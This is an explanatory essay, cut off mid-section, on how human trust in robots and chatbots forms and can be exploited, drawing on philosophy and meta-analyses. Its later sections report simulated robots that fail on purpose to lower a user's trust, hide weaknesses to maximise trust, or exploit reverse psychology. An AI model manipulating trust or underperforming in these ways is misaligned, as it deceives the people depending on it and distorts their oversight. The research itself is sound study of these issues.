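# Trust in Robots and AI: How It Is Won and How It Is Exploited

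## What it means to trust a machine

Trust in robots and AI is people's willingness to depend on a machine, and to risk being harmed by it, because they expect it to serve their goals. Engineers and psychologists first studied it in factories, in cockpits and on ships. It now also concerns social robots, which interact with people through speech, gaze and gesture, and chatbots, some of which companies sell as friends or romantic partners. Most users cannot fully understand these machines or check much of what they do. People get little from the machines if they never trust them, but those who trust too easily can be harmed when a machine fails or someone exploits their trust.

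The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on an automated navigation system to track the ship's position out of sight of land. When the system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, discusses this case alongside one from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

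In the first case, the sailors' dependence on the navigation system was what made it worth having, not just a sign of carelessness. Officers save very little work if they must constantly redo the system's work by hand. The wary operators had their reasons too. One plant worker, quoted by the researcher Shoshana Zuboff in 1988, used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable once computerisation removed those signs. The worker then had only a display and had to choose whether to depend on it. Lee and See argue that trust guides people in this choice when a system has become too complex for anyone to understand completely.

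Lee and See's definition of trust is among those that robotics researchers use most, according to *Overtrusting robots* by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues. Lee and See define trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent, either another person or a piece of automation, to help them reach their goals, although the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable if it goes badly. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter, because a person has no need to trust an agent if the outcome is guaranteed or if they have nothing to lose.

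*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about trust in colleagues and bosses. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This willingness can differ from a person's attitude, as when a parent thinks well of a self-driving car but refuses to put a baby in it. Usually, though, the willingness develops from the attitude once a person has weighed the risk.

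Mayer and colleagues also argue that trust is more than prediction. An employee whose boss always "shoots the messenger" can predict the boss perfectly, so she keeps bad news to herself. A chatbot that steered every conversation towards its maker's products would be just as predictable, and users would have no more reason to confide in it.

### What people base trust on

Earlier writers had proposed as many as ten features that make one party trust another. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill within a particular domain, so a good analyst may deserve trust with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. Trust comes from perceiving these qualities in the other party,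 and the perception may be wrong.

Their example is a junior employee looking for a mentor. An honest manager who does not know the company cannot help much, and a kind but incompetent one could damage the employee's career. Even if a manager has great ability and known integrity, the employee might not admit a mistake to someone with no particular attachment to them, because the manager might use the information for the company's good at the employee's expense. To feel safe admitting it, the employee also needs to believe that the manager is benevolent.

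Lee and See describe trust in machines in terms of performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Ability corresponds to performance, and integrity corresponds more loosely to process. Benevolence is harder to apply because, they say, automation has no intentions of its own, although it embodies those of its designers. Writing long before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation, they added that people still attribute motives to automation, and may do so more as it becomes sophisticated and takes on human characteristics such as speech.

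These grounds can also appear in a different order. Between people, faith in someone's goodwill tends to come last, after a record of reliable behaviour. In an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for placed high trust in its purpose from the start. Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) reported empirical support for distinguishing between dimensions of trust in robots, and pointed to the role of social behaviour in shaping trust over repeated interactions.

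### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a system deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Reliance is acting on a system's output or help and, unlike an attitude, can be observed.

Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* gives an example of reliance without trust. Somebody has deliberately poisoned food in the local shop, but customers with nowhere else to go anxiously keep buying there. They rely on the shop but no longer trust it. Suppose, to extend the example, that the owner has since made the shelves perfectly safe. The shop is now trustworthy and its customers rely on it, but none of them trusts it. A nurse is in much the same position if her hospital requires her to use an excellent dosing program that she suspects is bad.

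With robots the opposite combination causes more worry, and *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) puts it in its subtitle: trust without trustworthiness.

The distinction between trust and reliance also matters when reading experiments. A researcher who watches people follow a robot has measured reliance, which can have causes other than trust. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about a system. That attitude shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. What people report can also differ from what they do. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, whose work Lee and See cite, found that people tended to say they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused.

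Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand. Overtrust is more trust than the system's abilities or intentions warrant. Undertrust is less trust than its abilities warrant, so that a person refuses good help. Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and undertrust, which they call "distrust", below it.

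Trust that matches a machine's capability on average can still be misplaced. In their terms, trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability change a person's trust only slightly. It has low specificity when it attaches to the whole system or its long-run record rather than to a particular function at a particular moment. Someone who relies on a chatbot for translation but checks every legal citation it produces has fairly specific trust, unlike someone who believes the citations because the translations were good.

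That graph has only capability on its horizontal axis, but people misjudge other things too. Aroyo and colleagues describe a gap between the intentions and goodwill that some people attribute to a robot and what the robot is actually capable of. A user could know a robot's exact error rate and still misjudge whether it has intentions or goodwill. Philosophers have long argued about whether it is always a mistake to expect goodwill from a machine.

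### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Baier holds that trust differs from reliance because it depends on another's goodwill. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits, not his goodwill towards them. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another's possible but unexpected ill will, which is why betrayal hurts in a way that failed reliance does not.

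Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. He is arguing against the European Commission's expert group on AI, which in 2019 proposed trust in the technology itself as well as in the organisations behind it. He compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do something, whatever their motive. Baier's affective account requires goodwill. The normative account requires that the trusted party understand what it ought to do and be able to take the blame for not doing it.

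The rational, affective and normative accounts of trust all involve confidence, competence and vulnerability, and Ryan grants that AI can meet those conditions. But he argues that an AI system feels nothing about being relied on and that nobody can sensibly hold it responsible, so it fails the affective and normative tests. It passes the rational test, but he rejects the rational account of trust. He borrows a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they could trust him, which seems wrong.

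Ryan's argument settles less than it appears to, because anyone who uses "trust" to mean a confident prediction can accept it and just use a different word. Ryan also considers only narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, which is a poor description of today's chatbots. That limit probably matters less than it might seem, because a wider range of abilities does not by itself bring feelings or responsibility. His argument stands until somebody shows that newer systems have one or the other.

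Other philosophers set different limits on what can be trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only "agents, natural or artificial". The artificial agents she has just mentioned are firms and government bodies, so the phrase isn't clearly meant to include robots.

Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitment instead of goodwill. If a colleague usually brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, she has not betrayed you on a day when there are none, but you would have a grievance if the two of you had planned to eat together. When a chatbot's output includes a promise, we therefore have to ask who, if anyone, has made a commitment, and the company is the obvious candidate.

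Ryan also concludes that trust is placed in the people behind the machine. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani had suggested that people can trust a whole network of humans, organisations and software, such as eBay. Ryan replies that eBay's users rely on its algorithms but trust the company and its staff. The difference matters to him because a carmaker could avoid blame for a self-driving car's crash if the car itself were what broke the trust. Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, describe a similar idea as "translated trust", in which trust in a technology follows from trust in the experts who made it. This view makes it clear who is responsible, but it seems doubtful as psychology, since many people who confide in a chatbot have presumably never thought about its engineers.

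Mark Coeckelbergh starts from how robots appear to the people who deal with them. He argues that a robot that comes across as a social partner can support "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust", even though it does not meet the criteria for trust between humans. Ryan replies that quasi-trust is just misplaced trust and can deceive people about what AI can do. This only partly addresses Coeckelbergh's point, because he is describing something people do, and they can do it even when they know the robot's limits. Tavani imagines a robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot, that refuses to drive through a red light when Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down by "him", but that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal.

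Carli and Najjar accept much of the philosophical case against trusting robots but doubt that it will change anyone's behaviour. People feel trust before they reason about it, and anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to nonhuman things, comes naturally to everyone. Carli and Najjar propose that designers work out the minimum trust each robot needs for its task and aim for that.

### What changes when people expect goodwill

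One could try to avoid the dispute by choosing whichever concept of trust explains more. Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, does this for trust between people, using a game from economics. Francesca can give George $20, with which he will earn $80, and he then decides whether to return any of it. Suppose she gives him the money because she thinks he sees her as an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. Most philosophers would say she doesn't trust him. Nickel points out that stable cooperation could still develop, so someone who wants to explain cooperation has no reason to restrict trust to reliance on goodwill.

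By the same reasoning, a broad concept of trust is suited to explaining why a crew follows a navigation system. It is less useful for explaining exploitation, where what a person expects of the other party affects what that person will do. Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus the belief that the other party will come through, from affective trust, which adds the expectation that the other party ought to come through and will do so for that reason. People can have affective trust in a machine whether or not the machine merits it.

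Some experimental evidence suggests that beliefs about a partner matter even when its behaviour does not change. In a study described by Lee and See, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some could hand a pump over to an automatic controller, while others could hand it over to what they thought was another operator but was really the same controller. In the "human" condition, people who thought that others found them untrustworthy delegated more. Among those who knew they were dealing with a machine, the decision did not depend on how they thought others saw them. The task was industrial control with no friendly voice, so the study cannot show how people treat a robot that talks, but participants did bring a social concern to a device merely because they took it for a person.

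A person who expects only performance can protect herself by checking the results and dropping a system that fails. Expecting goodwill weakens this protection. Baier compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots, and someone who secretly follows a friend's car to make sure he drives straight home has arguably stopped trusting him. Judith Baker argued that trusting a friend can even require setting aside evidence of his guilt. This kind of trust has many merits between friends, but a user who extends it to a commercial product stops checking the product and feels disloyal if she starts again.

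She may also tell it more. The junior employee needed to believe in the manager's benevolence before admitting a mistake, and a lonely user who thinks a companion app cares about her has the same kind of reason to tell it about her debts or her marriage. Aroyo and colleagues give the example of robots that simulate empathy so that people will believe in it and respond in a certain way. Baier wrote that trust is always an invitation to confidence tricksters. Someone who regards the same app as a text generator can still get bad advice from it, but she has much less reason to tell it about her debts or to mistake a sales pitch for a friend's opinion.

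## What leads people to trust a robot or chatbot at first contact

Someone meeting a robot or chatbot for the first time has no record of its successes and failures, so they judge it by what they can see and hear, and perhaps by what they know of the company behind it. A trust cue is a visible feature from which people infer that a system deserves trust. For example, a robot that turns its eyes to a speaker seems to be paying attention, and a chatbot that answers fluently seems to know its subject. Either impression may be correct, but a newcomer can't check it yet.

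Many of these inferences depend on anthropomorphism, which is easily triggered. In a non-representative survey of 8,000 robot vacuum users by the company Shark, more than half had named theirs, and 63% of them said it had a personality. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) cites this survey and takes two explanations from the psychologist Nicholas Epley. People who lack company look for it in objects, and people faced with something unpredictable make sense of it by treating it as a person. The second explanation fits first contact well, since a new user knows far more about people than about the machine.

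### Do people apply social rules to computers?

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University argued that people respond to computers socially and automatically, whatever they believe about computers. Researchers call this idea "Computers Are Social Actors". In its founding experiment, from 1994, students read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and took a test. The computer then displayed their results and praise for its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and others on an identical one in the next room.

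People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks "how did I do?" than to a third party, and students in one experiment treated computers the same way. They rated a computer 5.6 on average when they answered on that computer and 4.5 when they answered on a different one. They later denied having been polite, according to *Mobile Health Interventions*, a review of health apps. In other experiments, people preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer on their own colour-coded team, according to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*.

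Reeves and Nass attributed this to evolution. For most of human history, only living creatures, and mostly humans, behaved in socially rich ways, so people react to social signals without first considering where they come from. If so, experience with computers should not change this reaction.

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) tested that prediction by repeating the politeness experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands. Participants gave the computer an average rating of 5.7 whether they rated it on that computer or on another one. Heyselaar suspects that the original effect came from novelty. Students in the early 1990s used computers mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that gave praise was strange to them. If that is right, people will also stop responding socially to chatbots and robots as they get used to them.

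The result is strong evidence against the claim that social responses never wear off, at least for politeness. It is weaker evidence that novelty was the cause. The original experiment had about ten people in each group, so chance may have inflated the large difference it found. Heyselaar also points out that people today might assume the two computers share data, and so be polite on both.

The prediction about chatbots is even more doubtful. The experimenters had made their computer as unsociable as they could, so it had no face or voice and never called itself "I". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that such studies typically involved a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules. Current chatbots, however, can adapt to a user over many conversations. People could therefore stop being polite to the 1994 computer and still respond socially to a chatbot.

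Some evidence suggests that people's social response to chatbots has weakened but not disappeared. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 study of chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still increased social presence, the feeling of dealing with somebody, but the effects were generally smaller than before. Surveys about politeness to AI are less informative, because they ask about deliberate behavior, while Reeves and Nass described a reaction that people deny having. In a Barna Group poll described in Speech Technology's *Not So Natural Language*, three in four Millennials and members of Generation X who regularly use generative AI said they try to be polite to it.

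People may not need to treat a machine fully as a person to trust it. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared artificial partners with human partners who performed equally well. People shared less money with the artificial partners, felt less guilt towards them, and rated them as less likeable and less competent. Yet they relied on the artificial partners in risky situations about as much as on humans, and disclosed about as much personal information to them. The evidence for equal reliance was strong, but the evidence on self-reported trust was ambiguous and varied widely between studies.

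### The cues and what people infer from them

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) combined data from 44 studies and 4,147 participants to estimate how much different cues raise trust. It counted chatbots and voice assistants as social robots. Its results are correlations, where 0.10 is small, 0.30 is medium and 0.50 is large.

| Kind of cue | Example of a comparison | Correlation with trust |
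|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Humanlike or machinelike robot | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Voice | Human or machine voice | 0.13 |
| Face and gaze | Robot with or without eye gaze | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Language | Humanlike or impersonal wording | 0.22 |
| Movement | Smooth or jerky movement | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Other cues | Touch allowed or not | 0.08 to 0.34 |

The average effect across all cues was small, between 0.14 and 0.17. Each result is a range because some studies reported only that an effect was not significant, so Xu and colleagues calculated the averages twice, once counting those effects as zero and once leaving them out. They excluded studies that measured trust through behaviour, so the figures reflect what people said about a robot, not whether they relied on it.

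A human form suggests that a robot has a mind. In one study that Xu and colleagues describe, people who worked with a humanlike robot felt less responsible for the task than people who worked with a machinelike one. Even so, appearance affected trust less than the other main cues did. One possible reason is the "uncanny valley", the revulsion that people may feel when a machine looks almost, but not quite, human. A childlike form might work differently, by suggesting that the robot is harmless and deserves patience when it makes mistakes, but comparing humanlike robots with machinelike ones does not test that.

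Gaze suggests that a robot is paying attention and that somebody is watching. A robot with eye gaze put people under more moral pressure than one without it, and was better at getting them to donate voluntarily. Movement is an even more basic sign of a mind. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in the 1940s that people read motives into triangles and circles moving on a screen. People also trust robots more when they move smoothly. Some of this extra trust may be sensible, because jerky movement can mean that a robot is badly built.

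People tend to find human voices more credible than synthetic ones. Accent can matter too. In one experiment, a robot with a standard British accent seemed more credible than robots with regional accents. People also told a computer character less about themselves when its voice and face didn't match, with one human and the other machinelike. The figure for voice in the table may be out of date, since Xu and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2020 and synthetic speech has become much more natural since then.

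People judge a text chatbot mainly by its language. Fluent writing suggests competence because people usually need some knowledge of a subject to write well about it. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism*, an experiment with health chatbots, found that humanlike wording raised ratings of how natural, conscious and lifelike a chatbot seemed from 3.76 to 4.83. A somewhat more human appearance made the chatbot seem more likeable and sociable when its wording was mechanical, but made almost no difference when the wording was already humanlike.

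A chatbot can sound as fluent and confident when it is wrong as when it is right. A German lawyer interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) complained that chatbots present wrong results so believably that they are hard to tell from correct ones. The correlation of 0.22 covers several kinds of wording, so it gives no estimate for confidence alone.

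Warmth and empathy suggest benevolence, the quality the junior employee wanted in a mentor before admitting a mistake. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which people liked the robot Pepper better when it used warm language, which partly offset the damage from its errors. This should concern anyone who wants calibrated trust, because warm language doesn't make the errors less serious.

A label can be enough to suggest authority. Nass and colleagues showed people one television described as a specialist in news or entertainment and another described as a generalist. People liked the specialist more and found it more informative. The experiment measured opinions of televisions, so we can't use it to estimate how much more people would trust a chatbot that called itself a doctor.

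The maker's name presumably works through what Carli and Najjar call "translated trust", in which people trust a product because they trust its experts. The evidence for this is thin too. The 2019 chatbot study also varied brand familiarity, but it measured social presence and attitudes to the brand, not trust. A bad reputation can put people off. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) mentions military robots that never came out of their boxes, often because they had a bad reputation or looked too complicated to operate.

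### Performance, appearance and the user's disposition

Hancock and colleagues wanted to know whether trust depends mostly on the robot, the person or the surroundings. They combined ten studies that reported correlations and eleven experiments. The experimental effects are differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Factor | Correlation with trust | Experimental effect |
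|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as reliability | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot's attributes, such as humanlike form and personality | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| User's characteristics | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Environment, such as the task and team | 0.11 | 0.47 |

Performance ranks first in both columns. The robot's attributes hardly mattered in the correlational studies but had a moderate effect in the experiments. The experimental figure for attributes, which rests on eight studies, is the better guide to what happens when a designer changes a feature. It is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23, close to what Xu and colleagues later found for language and movement. The experimental figure for performance is less secure because it comes from only two studies, although they agreed closely.

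The near-zero effect of the user's characteristics deserves little weight. It also comes from two experiments, and the paper lists an effect of −0.88 for one of them, which is hard to reconcile with an average of −0.02. Hancock and colleagues warned that the lack of findings might reflect a lack of research. A 2021 update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, found that factors in all three categories (human, robot and context) significantly influenced trust. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human-robot interaction* again identifies performance as a factor, and recommends improving it where users are unsure how reliable a robot will be.

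The cues can still matter at first contact. The studies in the 2011 analysis nearly always measured trust once, after people had dealt with a robot and could have seen how well it worked. The ranking therefore mostly reflects what people weigh when they have some performance to judge. Someone meeting a robot for the first time hasn't seen it work and has to guess how well it performs from its appearance and manner.

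Two military cases in the same paper show how performance and appearance can interact. A bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts for excellent work. The robot's good performance seems to have led to the anthropomorphism, rather than the reverse. In Iraq, soldiers never used an armed robot called SWORD in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. Those movements were both a cue and direct evidence of a fault.

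Making a robot more humanlike does not reliably win children's trust either. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 studies and separated social trust, such as whether a robot would keep a promise, from trust in its competence. Humanlike features did not significantly increase social trust, and some of the analyses linked humanlike behaviour to less trust in competence. But the studies could easily have missed a modest benefit, because the typical one was so small that it had only about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size the meta-analysis estimated. The researchers calculated that a two-group experiment would need 491 children in each group.

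People can also trust a robot on one kind of question but not another. Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015), in *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, had 56 adults make decisions alongside iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. The functional questions included which of two objects was heavier, and the social questions were about which item best suited a particular situation. The researchers observed whether people switched from their own answer to the robot's.

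People conformed to iCub's answers more on functional questions than on social ones. The few who followed iCub on social questions followed it less on functional ones, so trust in its measurements does not seem to be a first step towards trust in its social judgement. Conformity did not depend on how much people liked to be in control, how they felt about being influenced by robots, or whether the setting was cooperative or competitive.

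The participants seem to have considered what a robot is likely to be good at. A machine with force sensors may well judge weight better than a person, but sensors do not help it pack a child's swimming bag. Lee and See recommend this kind of specific trust, and the participants showed it towards a robot with a face. Gaudiello and colleagues did not compare iCub with a less humanlike machine, though, so they could not tell whether its form had any influence. The result may not carry over to chatbots, which answer social questions as fluently as technical ones. One daily user in the study by Beacock and colleagues credited AI with helping her leave an unfaithful boyfriend.

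### Personality and humanlike design in AI assistants

Developers can now change a chatbot's manner by rewriting its instructions. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders to adjust eight traits, including decency, vibrancy and neuroticism, while they discussed a stressful week, a nightmare or a difficult team with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The participants found the chatbot more humanlike and reported greater trust. They also valued being able to choose, so it is unclear how much of the trust came from the personality and how much from control over it. All but one had used chatbots before, so the study provides little evidence about people who are new to the technology.

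In three experiments with 395 people in total, Dregger and colleagues found that a chatbot's personality affected users' satisfaction, their intention to keep using it and their sense of social presence. These effects don't show that trust rose, because someone can enjoy a chatbot's company and plan to use it again without believing the figures it gives. The experiments also suggest that people see machine personalities somewhat differently from human ones. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over, but extraversion did not emerge as a distinct trait.

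Larger reviews give designers little reason to assume that a more humanlike assistant will always do better. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025) describes humanising chatbots as a common strategy but says its general effectiveness remains unclear. In *Automated social presence in artificial agents*, Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues (2026) combined 165 studies covering 54,917 participants, and they also describe earlier findings as mixed. In marketing, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) drew on 327 studies for *Automated Versus Human Agents* and concluded that customers may be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but value their performance. This agrees with the ranking in Hancock and colleagues' analysis.

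There is less evidence on differences between countries. Dregger and colleagues cite work reporting that culture is one influence on how readily people anthropomorphise, and Hancock and colleagues listed culture among the gaps in research on trust in robots. Beacock and colleagues interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and people in all three countries described feeling more capable because of AI. The sample was small and included only regular users, so the study cannot show whether a friendly voice or a confident answer wins more trust in one country than in another.

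### How little a cue can cost

The personality sliders show how easily a cue can change without any change in the quality it suggests. When a participant moved "decency" from one to five, the software changed the instructions it sent to the model with each message. The replies might sound kinder, but they came from the same model and did not reflect any greater goodwill towards the user.

Most of the other cues can also be added without improving a robot's advice. A company can give the robot a pleasant voice, make its eyes follow the speaker or call it a specialist. A few cues are harder to fake. Smooth movement requires decent motors and control software, and a well-known maker has a reputation to lose, although a fraudster can still use its name. The easier a cue is to produce, the more it attracts mimics, which are people or machines that display the cue without having the quality it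 stands for.

The tutoring computer of 1994 was already a mimic in this sense. The experimenters told students that it chose facts to suit what they knew, but everyone saw the same 20 facts in the same order. It told every student that they had answered the same 8 of 12 questions correctly, although the questions had no objectively correct answers. It then praised itself for providing useful facts, and students who rated it on the same machine gave it higher marks than the other students did.

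## How trust changes with use and how a system can steer it

First impressions of a machine matter less once someone has watched it work for a while. To predict how trust will change, researchers often treat it as a number that rises or falls after each task. A robot can use these predictions to choose its actions partly for their effect on the user's trust. Chatbots can influence trust without predicting it, because developers train them partly on what users like.

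### Trust as a running score

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model around three earlier findings. A person's trust depends heavily on what it was a moment ago, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it settles down as the person gains experience. The model keeps two totals, a for good experiences and b for bad ones. Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to a, and each failure adds w_f to b. Together a and b define a Beta distribution, which is a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1, and the predicted level of trust is its mean:

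trust = a / (a + b)

Suppose someone starts with a = 6 and b = 4, perhaps because the robot made a decent first impression. Their trust is 6/10, or 0.60. The robot then succeeds five times. If w_s is 1, a rises to 11 and trust rises to 11/15, or 0.73. Then it fails once. If w_f is 3, b rises to 7 and trust drops to 11/18, or 0.61. One failure nearly cancels out five successes, and the robot would need nine more successes to bring trust back to its level before the failure.

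The same failure would matter less after a long record of success. If the robot had succeeded 100 times instead of five, trust would have reached 0.96, and one failure would have lowered it only to 0.94. In the long run, trust in a robot that succeeds a fraction r of the time settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With the weights above, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. For someone who weights failures and successes equally, it settles at 0.90. Two people can therefore watch the same robot and reach different levels of trust, and the difference will remain even with more experience.

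Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones detected threats imperfectly, and people reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first ten reports and then one report in every ten. Its typical error was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for adapted versions of two older models.

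The model fit most participants, but some people's trust swung widely throughout, and four people reported very low trust almost all the time. The experiment also suited the model because each trial had a clear result that people could see at once. Someone who asks a chatbot about tenancy law may never find out that the answer was wrong. If they count every confident answer as a success, b never rises and the predicted trust climbs towards 1, however bad the chatbot is.

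### Faults that people saw and forgave

People can also see a machine's faults clearly and still not hold them against it. In *Expectations Vs. Reality*, Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues (2021) had 68 people play a treasure hunt with a faulty iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Players had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs and win €7.50, and they could touch iCub's torso to get a hint. An earlier group of 61 people had played the same game with an iCub that worked properly.

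This time, iCub wished the players good luck in a distorted voice. Later it stopped abruptly while pointing and turned one of its spoken hints into noise. Finally it slumped over with a loud electrical sound and restarted. People in an online study had rated these faults as the most severe of several candidates. For about half of the players, iCub also explained each fault afterward, for example by saying that its speaker had problems. Real technical problems kept iCub from performing the full set of four faults for five people, so the analysis covers the other 63.

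Only 22 players noticed all four faults. The questionnaires showed no clear loss of trust compared with the reliable robot, and all 15 players who found the five eggs accepted iCub's offer to stake their prize on finding a sixth. Some players said afterwards that faults are normal in robots and that these hadn't mattered much because iCub kept working.

The players' behaviour is harder to interpret. They found fewer eggs than the earlier group and were less likely to go back to iCub for another hint when a search failed. But they were already behind when the only fault they had heard was the distorted greeting. They were also older, averaging 38 compared with 31, and several said the prize was much less than their hourly pay. Any of this could explain the difference.

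The comparison between players who did and did not hear explanations is more reliable, because the researchers assigned people at random. The explanations did not increase trust. Players who heard them asked for fewer hints (9.7 on average, against 12.3) and tended to rate iCub's information lower, although the hints were identical. By being open about a fault, the explanations may have drawn attention to it.

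The result fits Guo and Yang's model if players were judging the hints rather than the machinery. The hints stayed correct throughout, and even the garbled one appeared as text on a screen behind the robot. That reading is plausible, but it shows a weakness in the model, which can't predict anything until someone decides which events a user will count as failures. The experiment provides little evidence about how people would react to a robot that moved smoothly but gave wrong directions.

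### Robots that plan around trust

A robot that can estimate how its successes and failures will affect someone can consider those effects when deciding what to do next. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) extended their earlier paper, *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, in which a person and a robot arm clear a table together. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or moves the object instead. The team scores points as follows.

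| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three plastic bottles | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The robot can't observe trust directly, so it estimates trust from events on the table. It plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method that finds the actions with the highest expected total score when some relevant facts, here the person's trust, are hidden. To use this method, Chen and colleagues needed to know how events change trust and how trust changes people's decisions. They learned both from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object.

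A robot that didn't account for trust went for the wine glass first, because it was worth the most points, and nervous people stopped it. The trust-aware robot cleared the bottles first and the glass last. People had little reason to stop it from moving a bottle, since dropping one carried no penalty, and by the time it reached for the glass they had seen it succeed several times.

This worked both online, with 201 people, and in a laboratory, with 20 people and a real arm. Online, people stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. In the laboratory, they stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. The trust-aware teams scored significantly more points in both experiments. Average trust over the session did not differ significantly between the two robots, but the better order meant that the robot attempted the risky object when people's trust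 was already fairly high.

In these experiments the robot never dropped anything, so people who stopped it from taking the glass trusted it too little, and clearing the bottles first corrected that. But lifting a plastic bottle is weak evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass. A clumsy robot could also clear the bottles first, and its partners would presumably trust it with the glass just as much.

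Chen and colleagues considered a clumsy robot, but only through calculation and simulation. They assumed it would drop the glass 90% of the time, allowed it to fail on purpose, and lowered the value of a bottle to 0.3 points. In the best plan, the robot reached for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person stepped in, the robot could infer that their trust was already low and reach for the glass. If the person let it take the can, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to lower their trust, so that they would step in when it reached for the glass.

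They also simulated a robot that tried only to maximise trust. It reached for the glass first, when people trusted it least and were most likely to stop it before they could see it fail. This kept its main weakness out of sight. Over 10,000 simulated rounds it scored −1.65 on average, compared with −1.36 for the robot that aimed for a good result and sometimes failed on purpose. That robot gave people a more accurate idea of the danger by faking failures with the bottles.

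### When a robot gains from being distrusted

Rewarding a robot only for its task and leaving trust out of its goals can still go wrong. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) gives an example from a simulation in which a person and a robot search 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear before going in. Wearing the gear takes time, and meeting a threat without it harms the person's health. Trust follows the Beta model, and a wrong recommendation counts twice as much as a right one.

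The outcome depends on what the robot assumes a distrustful person will do. In the paper's terms, it can assume disuse, where the person ignores the robot and uses their own judgement, or reverse psychology, where the person does the opposite of what it recommends.

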